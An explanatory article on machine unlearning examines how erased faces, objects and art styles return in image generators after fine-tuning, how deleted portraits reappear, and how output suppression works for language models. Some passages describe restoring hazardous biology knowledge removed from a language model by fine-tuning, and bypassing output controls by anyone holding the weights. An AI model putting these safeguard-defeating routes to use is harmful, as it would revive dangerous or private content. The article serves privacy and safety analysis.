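A company can correctly delete someone's data from a finished model and still bring it back by training the model further, as developers often do. Most of the evidence comes from image generators, and much of it concerns a different kind of removal than deletion requests typically involve.

### Deleting photographs and unlearning a face

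Suppose the photo service also offers a generator that draws pictures from written prompts. The woman could ask the company to remove the influence of her photographs, and the result would again be judged against a model retrained without them. She could also ask that the generator stop drawing her. The second request calls for concept unlearning, which removes a general category, such as a person's likeness, a film character or violent imagery, rather than particular training examples.

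Either request can succeed while the other fails. A model retrained without her own photographs may still generate images of her if her friends uploaded pictures of her. A model that no longer generates her image when someone types her name may still carry traces of her photographs. For concept unlearning, researchers also can't retrain a model for comparison, because nobody can list every image from which the original model learned the concept. Instead, they enter prompts and count how often the concept appears. In his 2025 slides, Suriyakumar warned that such tests often give "a false sense of success", which becomes apparent only after fine-tuning.

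### What fine-tuning brought back

The warning came from experiments he had run with Wilson and three others. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, and then fine-tuned the resulting models on other content of the same kind. They revised the paper in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026.

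In the main test they removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. They prompted the fine-tuned model for portraits of the erased people and checked the results with a celebrity-recognition program, which identifies more than 99% of the original model's portraits. In another test they removed automobiles, ships and birds, and fine-tuned on pictures of other things. The table gives the share of images in which the erased person or object was recognizable.

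| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 | 0.950 | 0.192 | 0.990 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 | 0.693 | 0.002 | 0.995 |
| MACE | 0.042 | 0.391 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| UCE | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

None of the fine-tuning pictures showed an erased celebrity, so the model can't have learned those faces from them. The information must have stayed in the parameters even though prompts no longer brought it out. Suriyakumar and colleagues call its return "concept resurgence". After they used MACE to erase ten celebrities, just 20 steps of fine-tuning caused it.

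The effect varies more than the celebrity figures suggest. Objects erased with MACE appeared slightly less often after fine-tuning. In a separate test that erased Iron Man, he came back in 37% of images with EraseDiff but only 10% with ESD. A stable result can also mean that the method removed little to begin with. After UCE was used to erase violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, 65% of the test images were still unsafe, and fine-tuning raised this only to 67%.

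Sometimes an erased object appeared in response to a prompt for something else, such as an automobile when the prompt was for an airplane. This happened for less than 1% of 2,000 prompts, but users cannot avoid it by choosing prompts carefully.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues, a separate team, also found in *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) that unrelated fine-tuning revives erased concepts. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), they fine-tuned in stages, starting with content close to the erased concept and moving further away. Every method they examined failed at some point.

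### Why one method held up better

ESD and EraseDiff unlearn by further training, which adjusts the parameters gradually until the prompt stops working. UCE calculates new weights directly with a formula. It changes only the cross-attention layers, which carry information from the prompt into the picture, so that a celebrity's name has the same effect as a general phrase such as "a celebrity". MACE combines a formula with further training, and its results lie between those of the other two approaches. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that the direct edit makes UCE robust. Direct editing suits names especially well, because a name is a specific word, whereas violence can appear in response to many words.

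They also fine-tuned only the layers that UCE had edited, and the erased celebrities still appeared in at most 0.4% of images. The erasure therefore did not last merely because fine-tuning had left UCE's edits alone. But UCE doesn't change the rest of the generator, which may still be able to draw a celebrity's face if prompted by something other than the name.

UCE held up much worse when researchers trained the model on the erased concept itself. In an experiment reported in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), researchers removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained small added modules on pictures in that style. After 100 steps, UCE, ESD and two other methods kept the style out of at most 18.5% of images, while AdvUnlearn kept it out of 72.5%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the celebrity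 test, because the new pictures could have taught the style afresh. But it shows that UCE's good result applies only to fine-tuning on other content.

### Two proposed causes

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a theory based on a simplified generator. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to predict the random noise that developers mixed into its training images. The simplified version makes this prediction by multiplying the noisy image by a matrix W. The erased concept corresponds to a set of directions, C, in the space of possible images, and unlearning succeeds if W produces nothing in those directions.

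The first proposed cause is overlap between gradients. Fine-tuning changes the parameters along a set of directions, S, that depends on the new images. If S overlaps with the erased directions, C, training can change the parameters along C again. The second is low curvature. Where the loss is nearly flat, the parameters can move a long way before it stops falling, so even a small gradient may cause a large change. In the simplified generator, the curvature along C depends on how much the new images vary there. With little noise (α = 0.9 in the formula below), reducing that variance from 1 to 0.01 makes the minimum change in the parameters about nine times as large.

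The paper concludes that any overlap between S and C, however small, is enough to cause some resurgence. It relies on this bound:

size of the gradient within C ≥ 2 × √(1 − α) × √γ.

Here α is close to 1 when the image contains little noise, and γ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix P_S P_C P_S, where P_S and P_C project onto S and C. γ is meant to measure the overlap between S and C, but it measures the worst case, which is usually zero. Suppose C is the first axis of a space and S is the plane through the first and second axes. S contains all of C, but the second axis is perpendicular to C, so γ is 0 and the bound guarantees only that the gradient is at least 0. The bound on the change in the parameters also contains γ and is uninformative for the same reason.

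A lemma in the paper's appendix gives a nonzero gradient within C without using overlap. Noise is present in every direction, and the unlearned generator predicts none of it along C, so training on any images will push it to start predicting noise there. But if the new images contain nothing along C, the generator learns to treat whatever it finds there as noise and remove it, which doesn't bring the concept back. The evidence for resurgence therefore comes from the experiments. The theory doesn't prove that overlap revives a particular face, though overlap and low curvature remain plausible causes.

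Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear models and that their experiments used academic benchmarks, not deployed products. The Stable Diffusion generators they tested were also old by 2026. *EraseAnything++* (2026) applies concept unlearning to Flux, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, and to the video generator Open-Sora. The rates measured on Stable Diffusion may not hold for such models. Newer unlearning methods may also hold up better under later training. In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026), fine-tuning clearly brought back an art style erased with two older methods, but the style returned only slightly when erased with the paper's own method.

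### When deleted photographs return

Individual photographs can also reappear after deletion. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted 300 portraits one after another from a generator of celebrity faces. They checked whether the model could still reproduce each portrait, first right after its deletion and again after all 300. With EraseDiff, 54% of the portraits that had passed the first check failed the second, compared with 8% for a method called SISS. These portraits reappeared because other people's portraits were deleted, without any fine-tuning on new data or attempt to recover them.

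The portraits that returned tended to be ones for which the model could still easily remove noise from slightly altered copies. Kim and colleagues therefore changed SISS to target the easiest of those copies instead of the original portrait, which cut the share that returned to 3%. These results are more relevant than the celebrity experiments to the woman who wants her photographs removed. A company that tests her deletion the day it happens would have to test it again after later requests.

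### Who is responsible for restored content

Suriyakumar and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether a developer must erase a concept permanently or whether responsibility passes to a user who accidentally restores it by fine-tuning. Their results are a good reason to require the developer at least to test for this. Someone who fine-tunes a published model on pictures of furniture may not know which people the developer erased, and so can't check for them. The developer does know, and could fine-tune a copy on harmless data before release to see whether those people reappear. The developer is harder to blame if a user deliberately trains the model on pictures of an erased person.

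A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can also restore the removed knowledge by training the model further. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, removed knowledge of hazardous biology from a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 64% to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on related documents for 200 steps then restored nearly all of the knowledge. After unlearning with two earlier methods, training on Wikipedia articles was enough to restore it.

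But McKinney and colleagues had saved the change that unlearning made to the parameters. When they added it to the fine-tuned model, the score fell again, even if the fine-tuning had used the hazardous documents themselves. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers could do this after every update with little computation, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the model.

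### Correcting the output instead of the model

Another approach, output suppression, keeps a model from producing certain content by correcting its output each time it runs. It doesn't change the parameters, so it doesn't remove the content from them. In *UCD*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) developed a version for language models, which write by repeatedly choosing the next word (or part of a word) according to probabilities.

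Their method, Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding, needs two smaller models that start from a base model without the unwanted data. The researchers fine-tune one on the forget set, the data to be removed, and the other on the retain set, the data whose effect should stay. The second is the "clean" model. For each possible next word, the method computes

log(new probability) = log(main model's probability) − α × [log(forget model's probability) − log(clean model's probability)],

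and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In this formula, α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the prompt is "Harry Potter attended" and only two continuations are possible. With α = 1, the formula multiplies the main model's probability by the clean model's and divides by the forget model's.

| Next word | Main model | Forget model | Clean model | Before rescaling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
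| Hogwarts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Cambridge | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.84 |

The correction is large because the two small models' predictions differ. On a prompt unrelated to the forget set, their predictions should be similar, so the main model's probabilities should barely change.

The method would exactly reproduce a retrained model if the two small models were as large as the main one, with one trained on the full data and the other on the retain set. Smaller models also work if the disagreement between them is proportional to the difference between the original and retrained large models. The researchers concede that this proportionality is unlikely to be exact, and they have no guarantee for the general case.

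They tested the method on two benchmarks, with a main model of 13 billion parameters and small models of 7 billion. One benchmark, TOFU, consists of questions about 200 invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the method's answers from those of a retrained model. But that task covers only ten authors and 200 questions, so the test could miss a modest difference. One question in the 10% task asked for the name of an author born in Baku. The original model gave the name it had learned. The retrained model made up another, Leyla Qasimova, and the corrected model gave that same name.

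MUSE News, the second benchmark, uses BBC articles. The first three columns of the table are scores for memory and knowledge. A privacy score of 0 means that an attacker learns no more about which articles the model trained on than they could learn from a retrained model.

| Model | Word-for-word recall of forgotten articles | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles | Privacy score |
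|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 0 |
| UCD | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference-based unlearning (NPO) with retain set | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 64.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59.0 |

UCD's results came closest to those of retraining. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set, also destroyed the model's knowledge of everything else.

These results depend on choosing α well. At α = 0.5 the privacy score was −99.9, almost the same as at α = 0.01, where the correction does very little. The researchers reported the best of four values, but a company that has not retrained its model can't tell which value comes closest to retraining. The company also needs a clean small model, which the researchers could not get for their own example, the Harry Potter books, without training one from scratch. When they used an approximately unlearned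 model instead on MUSE, knowledge of the retained articles fell from 34.3 to 28.1, and the privacy score hardly improved.

### Suppression as an answer to a deletion request

Suppose a company has trained a chatbot on the woman's posts and uses UCD to answer her deletion request. The chatbot's parameters do not change, so anyone who obtains them can run the chatbot without the correction. The correction also depends on a small model that the company trained specifically on her posts and must keep for as long as the chatbot is in service. That model may hold more concentrated information about her than the chatbot does, and she could reasonably ask the company to delete it as well.

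UCD also falls outside (ε, δ)-unlearning, because it produces no new parameters to compare with those of a retrained model. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge this and consider what unlearning should mean for such a method an open question. They warn that presenting UCD as "a form of permanent data deletion" could create accountability problems. In slides, Suriyakumar suggests a more modest use, as a middle ground for applications that need to unlearn repeatedly.

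Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that controlling outputs should be the main goal. They would prefer a model trained on someone's data but guaranteed not to reveal it over one that never used the data but might reveal the same facts. They are right that retraining alone can't prevent such disclosures, but they go too far in arguing that even certified indistinguishability from a retrained model ensures nothing about outputs. With small ε and δ, any behavior is about as likely in the unlearned model as in the retrained one. Most of their evidence concerns models whose parameters are merely close together, a much weaker condition. They also compare one model from a certified method with a retrained one, and show that the two relied on different parts of a forgotten image. But the guarantee is about how likely each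 possible model is, so two individual models can differ even when it holds.

They propose statistical guarantees, such as a limit on how often a model reveals private information. The woman would understand such a limit more easily than a value of ε. But the type they describe in detail holds on average, for queries that resemble the ones the company used to set the limit. An attacker can choose unusual queries, and someone with a copy of the parameters can bypass the output controls.
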